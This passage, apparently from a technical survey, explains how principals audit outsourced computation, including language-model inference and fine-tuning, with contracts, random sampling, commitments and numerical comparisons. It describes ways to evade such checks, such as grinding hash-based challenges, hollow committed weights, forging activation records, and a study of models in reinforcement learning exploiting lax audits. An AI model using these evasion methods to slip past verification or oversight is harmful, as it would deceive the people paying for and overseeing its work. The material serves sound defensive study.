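All of these contracts are designed for a worker that cares only about its average income. Many people and small firms would accept a lower average income for a steadier one. Proposition 2 shows that the contract with a single fee still keeps such a worker honest. Honest work earns a guaranteed profit because the audits never flag an honest result. Cheating is a gamble that pays no more on average, so a worker that dislikes risk has even less reason to cheat.

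The principal might then be auditing more than it needs to. Suppose a worker has 1,000 in savings and values money by its square root, so each extra unit matters less to it than the last. With a fee of 400 and a fine of 600, an audit rate of about 33% would keep this worker honest, instead of 40%. But if the worker is actually indifferent to risk, it will gain an average of 67 per job by cheating at the lower audit rate. Pham and colleagues recommend designing for a worker that is indifferent to risk, since the principal can't observe the worker's attitude to risk, and a worker that tolerates more risk than expected will cheat.

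Under the contract with two fees, however, even an honest worker's income varies at random. It earns 1,000 on a quarter of its jobs and 200 on the rest, and a worker that dislikes risk would refuse the contract if the average fee only just covered its costs. The variation would hardly matter to a large provider that handles thousands of jobs, but the owner of a single GPU who takes a few long jobs would want a higher average fee, which reduces the principal's saving.

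### Spreading money over many jobs

A worker with many customers has limited money to put at risk. In *Optimizing Fund Allocation for Game-based Verifiable Computation Outsourcing*, Liu, Ma and Zhang (2021) study a cloud provider that places a deposit on each job. The client sets a budget for each job to cover the fee and the expected cost of hiring a trusted third party to re-run it. The deposit serves as the fine, so the audit rate is c/(r + F). The deposit must be at least γ so that it can repay the client for an audit that exposes cheating.

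Let s be the sum of the budget and the deposit for one job. The budget is r + γλ, so s = (r + F) + cγ/(r + F), and the last term is the expected spending on audits. Solving for it gives

(s − √(s² − 4cγ))/2.

Expected audit spending therefore depends only on the sum, so an extra 100 from the client reduces it by as much as an extra 100 from the worker. With c = 400 and γ = 1,200, the smallest workable sum is 1,900, and the client then spends 300 on audits. Adding 500 to the sum reduces this to 220, and another 500 reduces it only to 176.

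Each addition saves less than the one before, so spreading spare money across similar jobs saves more than putting it all behind one. With two identical jobs and 1,000 to spare, an even split brings total audit spending down to 440, while putting everything behind one job leaves it at 476. Liu and colleagues divide the money into small units, give each unit to the job where it reduces audit spending most, and prove that this gives the best allocation. If audits cost the same multiple of the cost of the work for every job, a job three times as large gets three times as much money.

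With a single client, the client and the worker want the same allocation, because the total budget is fixed and whatever the client doesn't spend on audits goes to the worker as fees. With several clients, their interests diverge, because the worker wants to place its deposits where they raise its total fees most, which may not suit every client. Liu and colleagues have the worker divide its deposits among the clients first, and then each client divides its own budget.

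When jobs arrive continuously, the worker can reuse its deposit as soon as a client accepts a result. Suppose it has a deposit of 12,000 and ten finished jobs, each with a fee of 400. If it splits the deposit evenly across the jobs, clients have to audit 25% of them. If it releases the results one at a time with the full 12,000 behind each, the audit rate drops to about 3%, but each result has to wait until the client accepts the one before. In simulations, Liu and colleagues found that releasing one job at a time earned the worker more per job, while releasing several together generally shortened the delay. When the deposit was much larger than the cost of a job, releasing several together earned nearly as much with far less waiting, so they recommend it for large cloud providers. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses the same relation in a market for home GPUs, where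 the audit rate falls in inverse proportion to what the worker stands to lose.

### One penalty for a whole batch

The principal can make the whole payment depend on every job instead of dividing it between jobs. Tang and Pejó (2016), in *Game-Theoretic Framework for Integrity Verification in Computation Outsourcing*, consider a client that orders a large number of results, recomputes some of them and refuses to pay for any if it finds a fake. The client first decides what share of fakes it can tolerate. Honesty then requires that the probability of detecting that share exceed c/r, which is the deterrence condition with no fine. For each possible fee, the client works out how much checking it would need, then picks the fee with the lowest total cost.

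Tang and Pejó applied this to two algorithms that recommend films, using rating data from MovieLens and Netflix, and found that the best fee was only slightly above the cost of the computation. A simple example shows why. Suppose a client orders a million predictions and recomputes 100 of them, or one in 10,000, at random. If 5% are fake, the client has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one, so a fee 0.6% above cost is enough to make the fraud unprofitable. Smaller frauds are unprofitable too, because a worker that fakes one prediction in 10,000 saves 0.01% of its costs and runs a 1% risk of losing the whole fee.

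The fee stays this low only if the client sets the terms. Pejó and Tang's *A Game-Theoretic Model for Outsourced Computation Verification*, a later version of the model, adds a deposit and a fine, and whichever side makes the offer takes most of the gain. Pham and colleagues also assume that the client can easily replace the worker. If the worker could hold out for a profit of 50 per job, the total cost in Pham and colleagues' example with a fine of 600 would rise from 940 to 964. The increase is less than 50 because a worker with a higher fee needs fewer audits.

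*OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a case where audits take a great deal of computation. In federated learning, several clients train a shared model on their own private data and send in only the resulting updates. The clients are the workers here, and they can save effort by skipping training steps or resending old updates. To check a step without seeing the data, a committee re-runs it with secure multi-party computation, in which several machines compute jointly on data that none of them can read. For a small image model with five clients and 1,000 rounds of training, the team estimates that checking everything would take 1,920 seconds, checking 10% would take 192 and checking 1% would take 19.

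The team then calculated the deposit each audit rate λ would require. In their example, a client skips 100 of its 1,000 rounds, and the computation it saves counts as one unit. The client loses its deposit if an audit catches any of the skipped rounds, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − λ)¹⁰⁰. The calculation also allows for a 1% chance that an honest client fails and adds a 10% margin.

| Audit rate | Chance of catching the client | Deposit needed |
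|---|---|---|
| 10% | more than 99.9% | 1.11 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 1.12 |
| 1% | 63% | 1.76 |

Cutting the audit rate by a factor of ten therefore raises the deposit by a factor of only 1.59. If each round had a separate penalty, that penalty would have to be ten times as large. The deposit rises less because the client puts all of it at risk 100 times, and at an audit rate of 10% most of those risks are unnecessary.

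However, these deposits are meant to deter one kind of cheating. A client that skipped all 1,000 rounds would save ten units and lose at most 1.76, so it would come out well ahead unless it also forfeited its pay. Deterring it would take a deposit of about 11 at any of the three audit rates. Su and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration and advise choosing the deposit conservatively, partly because a client may gain more from corrupting a model than from saving computation.

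In these models, a larger fine also fully offsets a lower audit rate if the expected penalty stays the same. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tests that assumption on language models during reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. The experiment varied the audit probability and the fine while keeping their product at 1. Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones, whereas Becker's theory predicts no difference for an offender indifferent to risk. Each tenfold increase in the audit probability raised by about 4 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 6.5) the rate at which a judge preferred the trained model's answers to a baseline's. The result may not carry over to commercial providers, because a company can read the fine in its contract before it does any work, while a model in training responds to the penalties it actually receives.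 It is more relevant to workers that learn by trial and error what they can get away with.

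## Choosing what to check after the worker has committed

A random audit deters cheating only if the worker learns which work the principal will check when it is too late to redo it. The usual way to arrange this is to fix the order of events:

1. The worker does the work and sends the principal a commitment to its results and the intermediate values behind them.
2. A random number appears that neither side could have predicted.
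3. A rule agreed in advance turns that number into a list of pieces to check.
4. The worker opens those pieces, and the principal confirms that they match the commitment and then checks the computation.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of spot check to a 1999 paper on auditing programs that run on strangers' machines.

If the worker learned the random number before starting, it would compute the pieces selected for checking and fake the rest. Revealing the number after the work but before the commitment wouldn't prevent this, because the worker could fake everything at first, then compute only the selected pieces honestly before committing. When the principal checks 1% of the pieces, either cheat saves about 99% of the work.

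The worker also must not produce the random number itself. Many cryptographic protocols save a round of messages by taking the number from a hash of the commitment, so that the worker can't choose it directly. But the worker can work out which pieces will be checked before sending the commitment, and keep changing the fake slightly until none of the faked pieces is on the list. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, tried this attack on GPT-2, a small language model. They sampled ten pieces out of 25, two of which were false, so a single random draw would have exposed the fake 65% of the time. The attack got past the check after three tries on average, at about 12.5 milliseconds each. At that speed, even a sample that exposes 99.9% of fakes would delay the worker by only about 12.5 seconds. Using a hash this way is safe for protocols in which a fake passes perhaps once in 2¹²⁸ tries,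 but random samples miss fakes far more often.

The number therefore has to come from outside. The principal can send a fresh one after it receives the commitment, or both sides can use a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at set times. A beacon also lets a third party, such as an arbitrator, confirm that the principal didn't pick the sample to suit itself.

Lim and Yong point out several ways around the beacon. A worker could register many commitments and later pick the one with the luckiest sample, choose which of the beacon's past numbers to use, or resubmit the same job under a new name. To prevent this, someone other than the worker has to record exactly one commitment per request before the beacon produces its number. A worker can also refuse to open anything after seeing the list of what will be checked. Lim and Yong leave the penalty for refusal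 to whoever runs the service, but if it is lighter than the penalty for failing the audit, every cheat will refuse.

### Why the worker commits to intermediate values

In the running example, deterring a worker whose guesses are right 99% of the time took a fine of 99,600. Committing to the answers alone would not stop such a worker, but hashing the intermediate values as well brings the fine needed back down.

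Belenkiy and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that a worker who does a fraction of the work has only about that fraction's chance of getting the right hash, assuming the same is true of getting the right intermediate values. The worker can get the right hash either by hashing the right values, which takes work, or by luck, which happens about once in 10⁴⁸ attempts with a 160-bit hash. Mixing strategies doesn't help. If a method takes half the work of the full job and succeeds half the time, a worker who uses it on only half of the jobs does a quarter of the work and succeeds a quarter of the time.

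Theorem 3 turns this into a rule for the fine. A worker that does a fraction δ of the work saves (1 − δ)c. It gets the hash wrong with probability 1 − δ, so audits cost it (1 − δ)λ(r + F) on average. For this loss to be at least as large as the saving, λ(r + F) ≥ c must hold, since the factor 1 − δ cancels. The same condition applies to a worker that does nothing. In the running example, a fine of 600 is enough. The theorem requires a fine of at least r/λ, here 1,000, and a fee above the honest cost. The extra margin covers the tiny chance of guessing the hash.

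The assumption fails if a worker can get the intermediate values without computing them, for instance by copying another worker's record of the same job. An exact comparison of hashes also requires honest workers' machines to produce identical numbers, which they often don't when running language models.

### Planting tasks with known answers

A principal can choose its checks before the work starts if it can hide them from the worker. Golle and Mironov (2001), in *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, studied large computations split among paid strangers. One example is searching for the input that a known function turns into a given value, such as the password that produces a given hash. Nearly every worker's share of the search lacks that input, so a worker who skips the search and reports "not found" will almost always be right.

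The principal secretly picks a few inputs from the worker's share, applies the function to each, and adds the results to the list of targets. The worker can't tell the planted targets from the real one and has to report every match. With ten planted inputs, a worker that searches only 90% of its share finds all ten 35% of the time. The number of planted inputs has to stay secret too, because otherwise the worker could stop once it had found them all. The principal evaluates the function ten times to plant these inputs, while the worker may have to evaluate it billions of times.

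With a language model, the principal can plant questions that it has already put to a copy it trusts. Preparing each one takes as much computation as an ordinary job, although the principal can reuse it with other workers if they don't share information. This method needs no commitment or cooperation from the worker, so it suits resellers that would never agree to an audit. But planted questions, like the test questions that researchers put to resellers, fail if the worker recognises them.

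### How many pieces to check

Suppose the worker has committed to N pieces, b of them are bad, and the principal checks s pieces at random without checking any of them twice. The first check misses with probability (N − b)/N. If it does, N − 1 pieces remain, of which N − b − 1 are good, so the second misses with probability (N − b − 1)/(N − 1). The chance that all s checks miss is the product

(N − b)/N × (N − b − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − b − s + 1)/(N − s + 1).

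When the sample is a small part of the whole, every factor is close to 1 − b/N, and the chance of missing everything is about (1 − b/N)ˢ. Only the share of bad pieces appears in this formula, not their number. If 1% of results are wrong, the principal needs 0.99ˢ to be at most 0.05 for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the smallest s that achieves this is 299. The exact formula gives slightly smaller samples when there are few jobs:

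| Jobs | Wrong results | Audits for a 95% chance | Share audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 | 2.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 299 | 0.03% |

Dividing three by the share of jobs a worker cheats on gives roughly the number of random audits needed for a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The exact number is 59 for a worker that cheats on 5% of jobs, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. If an audit recognises only 80% of wrong results, the 1% case takes 373 audits instead of 299.

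These numbers apply to frequent cheating. Sampling usually misses a single wrong answer, even if that answer is decisive. If only one of a million results is wrong, 299 audits have a 0.03% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires 950,000 audits.

An audit rate high enough to detect a cheat may still not deter one, because deterrence also depends on the penalty. A rate of 0.03% is far too low if the worker loses only 1,000 for being caught on one job, but it is enough if the worker forfeits the payment for the whole batch, as in Tang and Pejó's contract.

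### Sampling inside one answer

An audit can also sample parts of the computation behind a single answer, as Lim and Yong do. A language model processes text through a series of layers, which they divide into chunks, about two per layer. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, has 47 chunks, and Llama-2-70B has 163. Each chunk's output is the next chunk's input, and the worker commits to the numbers at every boundary before it learns which chunks it will have to prove.

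For each selected chunk, the worker supplies a cryptographic proof that its output follows from its input and the registered weights. The principal can check this proof without having the weights. Neighbouring chunks share one committed set of numbers, so the worker can't claim one output for a chunk and feed a different input to the next.

The worker also has to prove the first and last chunks, whichever others are drawn at random. These tie the record to the customer's question and to the answer the customer received. Without them, the worker could submit a correct record of a different conversation. When Lim and Yong changed one token of GPT-2's answer after making the proof, the check on the last chunk failed. These two checks don't catch cheating in the middle, because a worker can make up numbers partway through the model and compute the last chunk honestly from there.

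Lim and Yong measured how the cost rises with the sample, using one short TinyLlama run:

| Random chunks proved | Time to commit and prove | Time to verify | Chance of covering one false chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 s | 0.9 s | 0% |
| 2 | 159 s | 1.5 s | 4% |
| 5 | 277 s | 1.7 s | 11% |
| 10 | 325 s | 3.7 s | 22% |
| all 45 | 1,256 s | 17.7 s | 100% |

Each row is a single measurement with its own random chunks, so the exact times are rough, but they show that sampling within an answer is a poor way to find a single false chunk. Proving five random chunks takes 22% as long as the full proof and finds the false chunk in 11% of cases. In about the same time, the principal could prove a random fifth of its answers in full and find the false chunk in about a fifth of cases. Sampling within an answer works better against model substitution, which makes nearly every chunk false. Proving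 two random chunks then almost always exposes the cheat and takes 13% as long as a full proof.

For Llama-2-70B, Lim and Yong proved the two end chunks and three chosen at random from the other 161. Each of those 161 chunks had a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of being selected. If a worker falsifies one of them in every answer, an auditor needs 37 audits for an even chance of catching it and 160 for a 95% chance. Each audit needs its own random draw. Lim and Yong can pack twelve short requests into one proof, which takes 182 seconds instead of about 20 minutes for twelve separate proofs. However, the twelve requests count as one audit because they share a single draw.

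They calculate that at a detection rate of 1.9%, the fine has to be at least 54 times the gain from cheating if the principal audits every answer, and 537 times if it audits a tenth of them. This is the worst case, in which the worker fakes only one chunk. A rational worker has little reason to do that, because it saves hardly any work. If all chunks take the same amount of work and the worker skips half of them, about 80 chunks are false, and three random checks find at least one of them 87.5% of the time.

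A worker that skips a fraction x of the chunks saves xc, and checking one random chunk exposes the worker with probability x. The deterrence condition becomes λx(r + F) ≥ xc, and x cancels to leave λ(r + F) ≥ c. Checking one random chunk of each audited answer therefore deters skipped work as well as checking the whole answer would, even though it usually misses a small fault. The same cancellation appears in Belenkiy and colleagues' Theorem 3.

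The argument assumes that a worker can't satisfy the checks without doing the work. Lim and Yong mention an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider with secret weights commits to weights that make the computation trivial, so its proofs are valid but the expensive model never ran. Registering a published model's weights makes this attack harder. The argument also doesn't cover a malicious worker, which may need to falsify only one chunk to change the answer.

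The method is still far too slow for everyday use with large models. The proofs need a version of the model that computes in whole numbers, and one short run of Llama-2-70B in that form took 13.5 hours. Committing and proving then took 21 minutes, and verification took 46 seconds. For TinyLlama, the whole-number version chose the same next token as the ordinary version in about 85% of positions, so the customer gets results from a slightly different model. Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, which plans to use the method in its network.

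### Auditing a fine-tuning job

Sampling works well for checking fine-tuning because fine-tuning repeats one kind of step thousands of times, and a worker has to skip many steps to save much money. A worker that runs only 7,000 of the 10,000 steps a customer ordered, but has to commit to a record of all 10,000, must fabricate 3,000 entries. Nine random checks will find at least one of them 96% of the time.

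To re-run step 5,000, the auditor needs the model exactly as it stood after step 4,999, along with the training data and the running averages that the training program keeps. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) has the worker save this complete state every few steps as a checkpoint. The worker commits to the checkpoints and to a record of each step before the auditor draws its sample. For each selected step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it and re-runs the training from there.

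They tested this on a 100-step job for a 7-billion-parameter model, with a checkpoint every five steps. They inserted two false reports and one skipped update, then drew ten steps at random. The audit passed the first seven and failed the eighth, step 35, where the record showed no change in the weights but the re-run did. Checking eight steps meant re-running 34, including some repeats, and took about 145 seconds, or 40% of the training time. The audit cost γ therefore depends on both the distance between checkpoints and the sample size. In this test, the auditor's own computer drew the sample after the worker had committed. That is good enough for an auditor who trusts its own machine, but it would not convince an arbitrator the way a public beacon would.

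Small faults remain hard to find. Ten random checks in a 200-step job miss a single bad step 95% of the time, and if there are ten bad steps, they miss all of them 59% of the time. Xia and colleagues therefore tried to target the steps most likely to be bad. Training programs record the model's error and the size of each weight update, and the team gave 80% of the checks to the 15% of steps where these values were most unusual.

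The directed sample cut the median audit time by 49% when the worker had used four times the agreed learning rate on five steps, and by 67% when it had done so on ten. The directed audit took 38% longer than a uniform one when the worker had skipped five updates, none of which looked unusual. Xia and colleagues set these sample sizes knowing where the bad steps were, which a real auditor would not know. The worker also writes the reports used to choose which steps to check, so it can make its bad steps look ordinary.

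Xia and colleagues' auditor sees the model's weights, which the owner of a commercial model would not allow. Jin and colleagues address this with AFTune, a system that divides a fine-tuning job into blocks, each covering a few layers over a few steps. The worker commits to the numbers at the edges of every block. The client later picks blocks, and a sealed-off processor on the provider's side recomputes them and reports only whether they match. Keeping these records made fine-tuning 11% to 36% slower for two language models and took 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples.

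Jin and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting several kinds of cheating on a model with 8 billion parameters. If the provider skips a quarter of the steps, checking 5% of the blocks detects the cheating 87% of the time. Poisoning a tenth of the training data is harder to detect because it affects only the blocks where data enters the model. A uniform sample of 20% of blocks detects it 36% of the time, while a sample of 10% concentrated on the input blocks detects it 98% of the time.

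The concentrated sample works only if the provider doesn't expect it. Jin and colleagues advise clients not to audit any of the job until the provider has committed to all of it. Because the checks run on the provider's machines, early audits could reveal where the client tends to look, and the provider could then cheat elsewhere.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to direct the sample even when the worker knows the rule. The method gives priority to the layers where a disturbance is most likely to change the model's output. Always choosing those layers would leave the others unaudited, so after the worker commits, the method uses the preferred layers with some fixed probability and a random selection the rest of the time. If half of the audits are random, and a random selection includes any given layer at least 20% of the time, then every layer has at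 least a 10% chance of being audited. The random audits leave fewer checks for the layers that matter most.

### Inspecting AI data centres under a treaty

Governments could use the same method to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system for rivals such as the United States and China. A country would declare what its AI data centres run, and foreign inspectors would have a random sample of that work recomputed.

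Devices on the data centre's network cables would hash the traffic. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later the inspectors would choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator would have to feed the matching data into isolated computers. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a similar design, in which an auditing computer repeats the calculation, compares the new hash with the recorded one and, if the check passes, releases only a signed message that the job complied with the treaty. In Cankaya's design, both countries supply computers for the recomputation and compare the results, since neither would trust the other's chips. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its work on a pilot version with a rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs.

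Here the devices on the cables make the commitment, whereas in the commercial schemes the worker makes its own. The operator therefore can't leave out a job that uses those cables, but it could still use a hidden cable or an undeclared building, so Cankaya adds guards, sensors and physical inspections.

A government that cheats while claiming to comply wants to remain undetected, and one confirmed violation would expose it. In the deterrence condition, the harm it would suffer from exposure replaces the fee and the fine. Inspectors can't set that harm in a contract, so they can mainly change the number of checks. The sampling formulas still apply. A few hundred checks would probably catch a country that breaks the rules in 1% of its recorded jobs, but a small sample could easily miss a single forbidden job among millions.

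Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, so even a low rate of false flags would be a serious problem. At a rate of one in a million, two million daily checks would give inspectors two false alarms a day. A mismatch could come from a deliberate violation, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. If inspectors treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will collapse, but if they accept every excuse, a cheat can blame a malfunction. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical errors before they rely on it, and to agree in advance on an investigation procedure that always determines whether the cause was technical error or malice.

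## Judging an audited answer when honest machines disagree

After the worker commits to its results and the principal draws a sample, someone has to decide whether each sampled answer is right. With a language model, rerunning the job and comparing the two texts would wrongly fail many honest workers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different answers, even though the most probable next token was always used.

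### Why honest runs differ

Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves the total at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A language model computes sums of thousands of terms, and a GPU splits each sum into blocks that it adds in parallel.

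How the GPU splits a sum into blocks depends partly on the batch, the group of requests that it processes together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that a different batch size changes the size and order of the blocks. A customer who asks the same question twice can therefore get different answers if other customers' traffic changed in between. Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason that answers vary. The type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the software version also affect the rounding.

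Rounding differences between machines are tiny, but they can decide a near-tie between two tokens, after which the model continues a different text. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, rounding differences in the first tokens of a reasoning model's answer can change its chain of thought and its accuracy. Most services also choose tokens partly at random, so even identical machines give different answers unless they use the same seed, the number that starts the random number generator.

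An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can keep small differences from growing. It feeds the question and the worker's answer into its copy and computes what the model would have chosen at each position, given the worker's text up to that point. This is also faster than generating a new answer, because the copy can process all the positions at once. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, put the gain in throughput at three to five times, which would reduce the audit cost γ to between a fifth and a third of the honest cost c.

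### Setting the threshold

Because honest machines can disagree, the auditor needs a measure of disagreement and a threshold above which it judges the answer wrong. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate d and the false-flag rate f.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, measured this trade-off for a network that divides a model between many owners' computers. Workers commit to the numbers that pass from one part of the model to the next, and checkers recompute them. A computer stores each number as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. When an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090 ran the same model, one exponent in 3,584 differed. When the RTX 5090 ran a quantized copy instead, about a sixth of them did. One of the system's four tests therefore limits the share of exponents that may differ:

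| Exponents allowed to differ | Detection rate | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.97% | 5.2% |
| 5% | 99.85% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 99.59% | 1.4% |

Wang and colleagues chose 5%. Deterrence depends on d − f, which is 98.0% at that setting and 98.2% at 10%, so a principal worried only about rational workers would do slightly better at 10%. A principal worried about malicious workers has a reason to accept more false flags.

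### Making every honest run identical

A principal can avoid thresholds if all honest machines produce exactly the same numbers. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that does this. Each request specifies the model, the software bundle, the driver version, the type of GPU and the seed. The service's own routines add numbers in a fixed pattern, first in pairs and then in pairs of pairs. The worker publishes encrypted copies and signed hashes of the request and the output. An auditor repeats the run inside a sealed-off processor and rejects the result if a single byte differs.

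In 10,000 runs on two machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs, every hash matched. If the runs were independent, this would put f below about 0.03%, but two machines are a small sample. Outputs also matched when the team varied the batch size by 20% or ran other programs on the same GPUs. During testing, faulty memory caused mismatches until the team turned on error correction.

The team did not measure d, since any substitution that changes the hashed output fails the comparison. However, if the hash covers only the text, a cheaper model that produces the same text would pass, as would often happen with yes-or-no labels. The worker can prevent this by also hashing the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token. Belenkiy and colleagues' hash of intermediate results also works for language models when the machines are identical.

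Alves and colleagues report that their routines add about 1.8% to the time an answer takes. Thinking Machines Lab had a larger slowdown when it made its answers independent of the batch size. A job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 55 seconds, or 42 after the lab improved one routine. The two teams started from different software, so a provider that already uses a highly tuned system could slow down by more than 1.8%.

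The restriction on hardware may matter more than the lost speed. When Alves and colleagues compared outputs from an A100 GPU and an H100, none matched. Every auditor therefore needs the same type of GPU as the worker, which is easy to arrange in one company's data centre but hard in a market of assorted home computers.

### Comparing internal numbers

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) tolerates small differences between honest machines. For every 32 tokens, the worker records the 128 largest activations (the numbers a model computes while producing a token) from the model's last layer. It packs their positions and values into 258 bytes, about 8 per token, and sends them with the answer. The auditor recomputes the activations in one parallel pass. With 16-bit numbers, an answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

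Large activations make a good record because rounding errors mostly affect small ones. Over 2,000 queries, 99.5% of the 128 largest values had the same exponent in both runs, compared with 91.5% of all values. In tests by Ong and colleagues, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and flagged no honest run, even when the two sides used different GPUs. Karvonen and colleagues found that its threshold, which is the same for all models, was too loose to catch small changes such as quantization. Classifiers they trained separately for each model on the same kind of record detected 4-bit weights from a few tokens.

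Activations alone don't prove that the model wrote the answer. A worker can let a small model write the text, then run the expensive model over it once to produce a genuine record. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this extra pass would cancel the worker's savings. But by their figure, a parallel pass has three to five times the throughput of normal generation, so the worker could still cut its costs by roughly half or more. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues also have the checker of the model's last part confirm that the recomputed numbers lead to the worker's tokens.

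### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens directly. Common software chooses a token at random by adding a random number to each token's logit and picking the token with the highest total. An auditor that knows the seed can add the same random numbers to its own logits. If it gets a total of 5.30 for "river" and 5.29 for "stream", and the worker's answer has "stream", the gap of 0.01 could easily come from rounding. A token with a total of 3.30 would leave a gap of 2, which honest machines rarely produce. The test caps very large gaps and averages over many tokens.

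The worker only has to provide its answer and the seed, and does no extra computation. The auditor needs the model's weights and must know how the worker's software chooses tokens. More than 98% of tokens match between honest runs, which leaves a cheating worker little freedom. But a slightly altered model often matches on more than 95% of tokens, so the auditor needs many tokens to distinguish it from the original.

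Karvonen and colleagues report how well the test separates cheating from honest runs at thresholds where f is at most 1%. Converting their scores for Qwen3-30B-A3B, their most difficult model, gives these average detection rates:

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% | 8% | 0% |
| 300 | 95% | 18% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 44% | 0% |
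| 3,000 | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The cache holds intermediate results for earlier tokens, and storing it in 8 bits saves memory. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. When the worker and the auditor had the same hardware and software, the test also detected the small change in temperature, using a few thousand tokens. A rational worker saves nothing by changing the temperature, so missing this change hardly weakens deterrence.

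The test can detect 4-bit weights from one long answer, but it needs a batch of answers to detect an 8-bit cache. The result then applies to the batch as a whole, so a worker can weaken the signal by altering only some of the answers. The team's second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. It has the same weakness as other activation records, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods when the stakes are high.

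### Auditing a model whose weights are secret

A customer of a closed model can't make these comparisons, because they have no copy to run. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead has the provider do the recomputation and prove the result. The provider first publishes a hash of its full-precision model. With every answer, it sends a commitment to the logits from the run. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer and reveals itself only after receiving the answer and the commitment.

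The provider then runs the full-precision model over the same tokens inside a sealed-off processor. At each token, it measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. The auditor receives these distances and a proof that the provider computed them correctly, but never sees the weights.

Honest 16-bit runs of LLaMA3-70B had a distance above 0.1 at 0.017% of tokens, compared with 1.7% with 8-bit arithmetic and 11% when an 8-billion-parameter model produced the answers. An answer fails if too many of its tokens exceed the limit. Guo and colleagues set the thresholds to keep f below one in 100,000, which makes the test weak for a single answer. Across four models and three sets of questions, it detected between 1.3% and 10.3% of 8-bit answers and between 42% and 99% of answers from a smaller model.

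Recording the logits slows the provider by at most 1%, but recomputing an answer takes 400 to 900 times as long as producing it. If cost is proportional to running time, a principal that wants to spend no more than 1% of c on audits can audit only about one answer in 40,000. The scheme therefore suits a provider with millions of requests a day.

| Method | What the worker provides | Detection rate | False-flag rate | Work per audit |
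|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenAI | Signed hashes, encrypted request and output | Any change in the hashed output | None in 10,000 runs | Full run on the same type of GPU |
| TOPLOC | 8 bytes per token | 100% in its own tests, lower for some quantization | None in its own tests | One parallel pass |
| Token-DiFR | The seed | 95% for 4-bit weights with 300 tokens | At most 1% | One parallel pass |
| VeriLLM | Committed internal numbers | 99.85% | 1.9% | One parallel pass |
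| IMMACULATE | Committed logits, then a proof | 1.3–10.3% for 8-bit arithmetic, 42–99% for a smaller model | Estimated below 0.001% | 400–900 times the original running time |

Wang and colleagues say that verifying an answer in VeriLLM takes about 1% of the resources needed to generate it, but their breakdown of a 1.37-second request lists 33 milliseconds for the checker's pass, which is 2.4%. Both figures are far below the fifth to a third that Karvonen and colleagues' throughput estimate implies. A likely reason is that Wang and colleagues timed single requests, whereas a busy provider generates many answers at once and so uses fewer resources for each.

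### Making up for a weak test

A principal can compensate for a low detection rate with more audits. Guo and colleagues consider a provider that cheats on 10% of requests and a test that detects 1% of wrong answers and never flags an honest one. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, so the principal needs about 3,000 audits for a 95% chance of catching it, as many as with a perfect test when one result in 1,000 is wrong.

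For a provider that cheats on 10% of requests, these are the audits needed for a 95% chance of at least one detection:

| Detection rate | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 29 |
| 42% | 70 |
| 9% | 332 |
| 1.3% | 2,303 |
| 1% | 2,995 |

A provider that uses 8-bit arithmetic for every request is much easier to catch. Even at a detection rate of 1.3%, 229 audits are enough.

If an audit detects cheating 1.3% of the time, the fee and fine for a single job must together be at least 77 times the gain from cheating to deter it, even if the principal audits every job. A weak test therefore works best when the provider stands to lose the whole contract.

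### Honest workers who face many audits

Repeated audits also give a test more chances to flag an honest worker. With VeriLLM's false-flag rate of 1.9%, an honest worker in the running example is flagged about once in 130 jobs and loses an average of 7.6 per job. The principal can offset this loss by raising the fee from 400 to about 408. But if it dismisses workers after one flag, an honest worker doing 1,000 jobs a day will typically be dismissed within hours.

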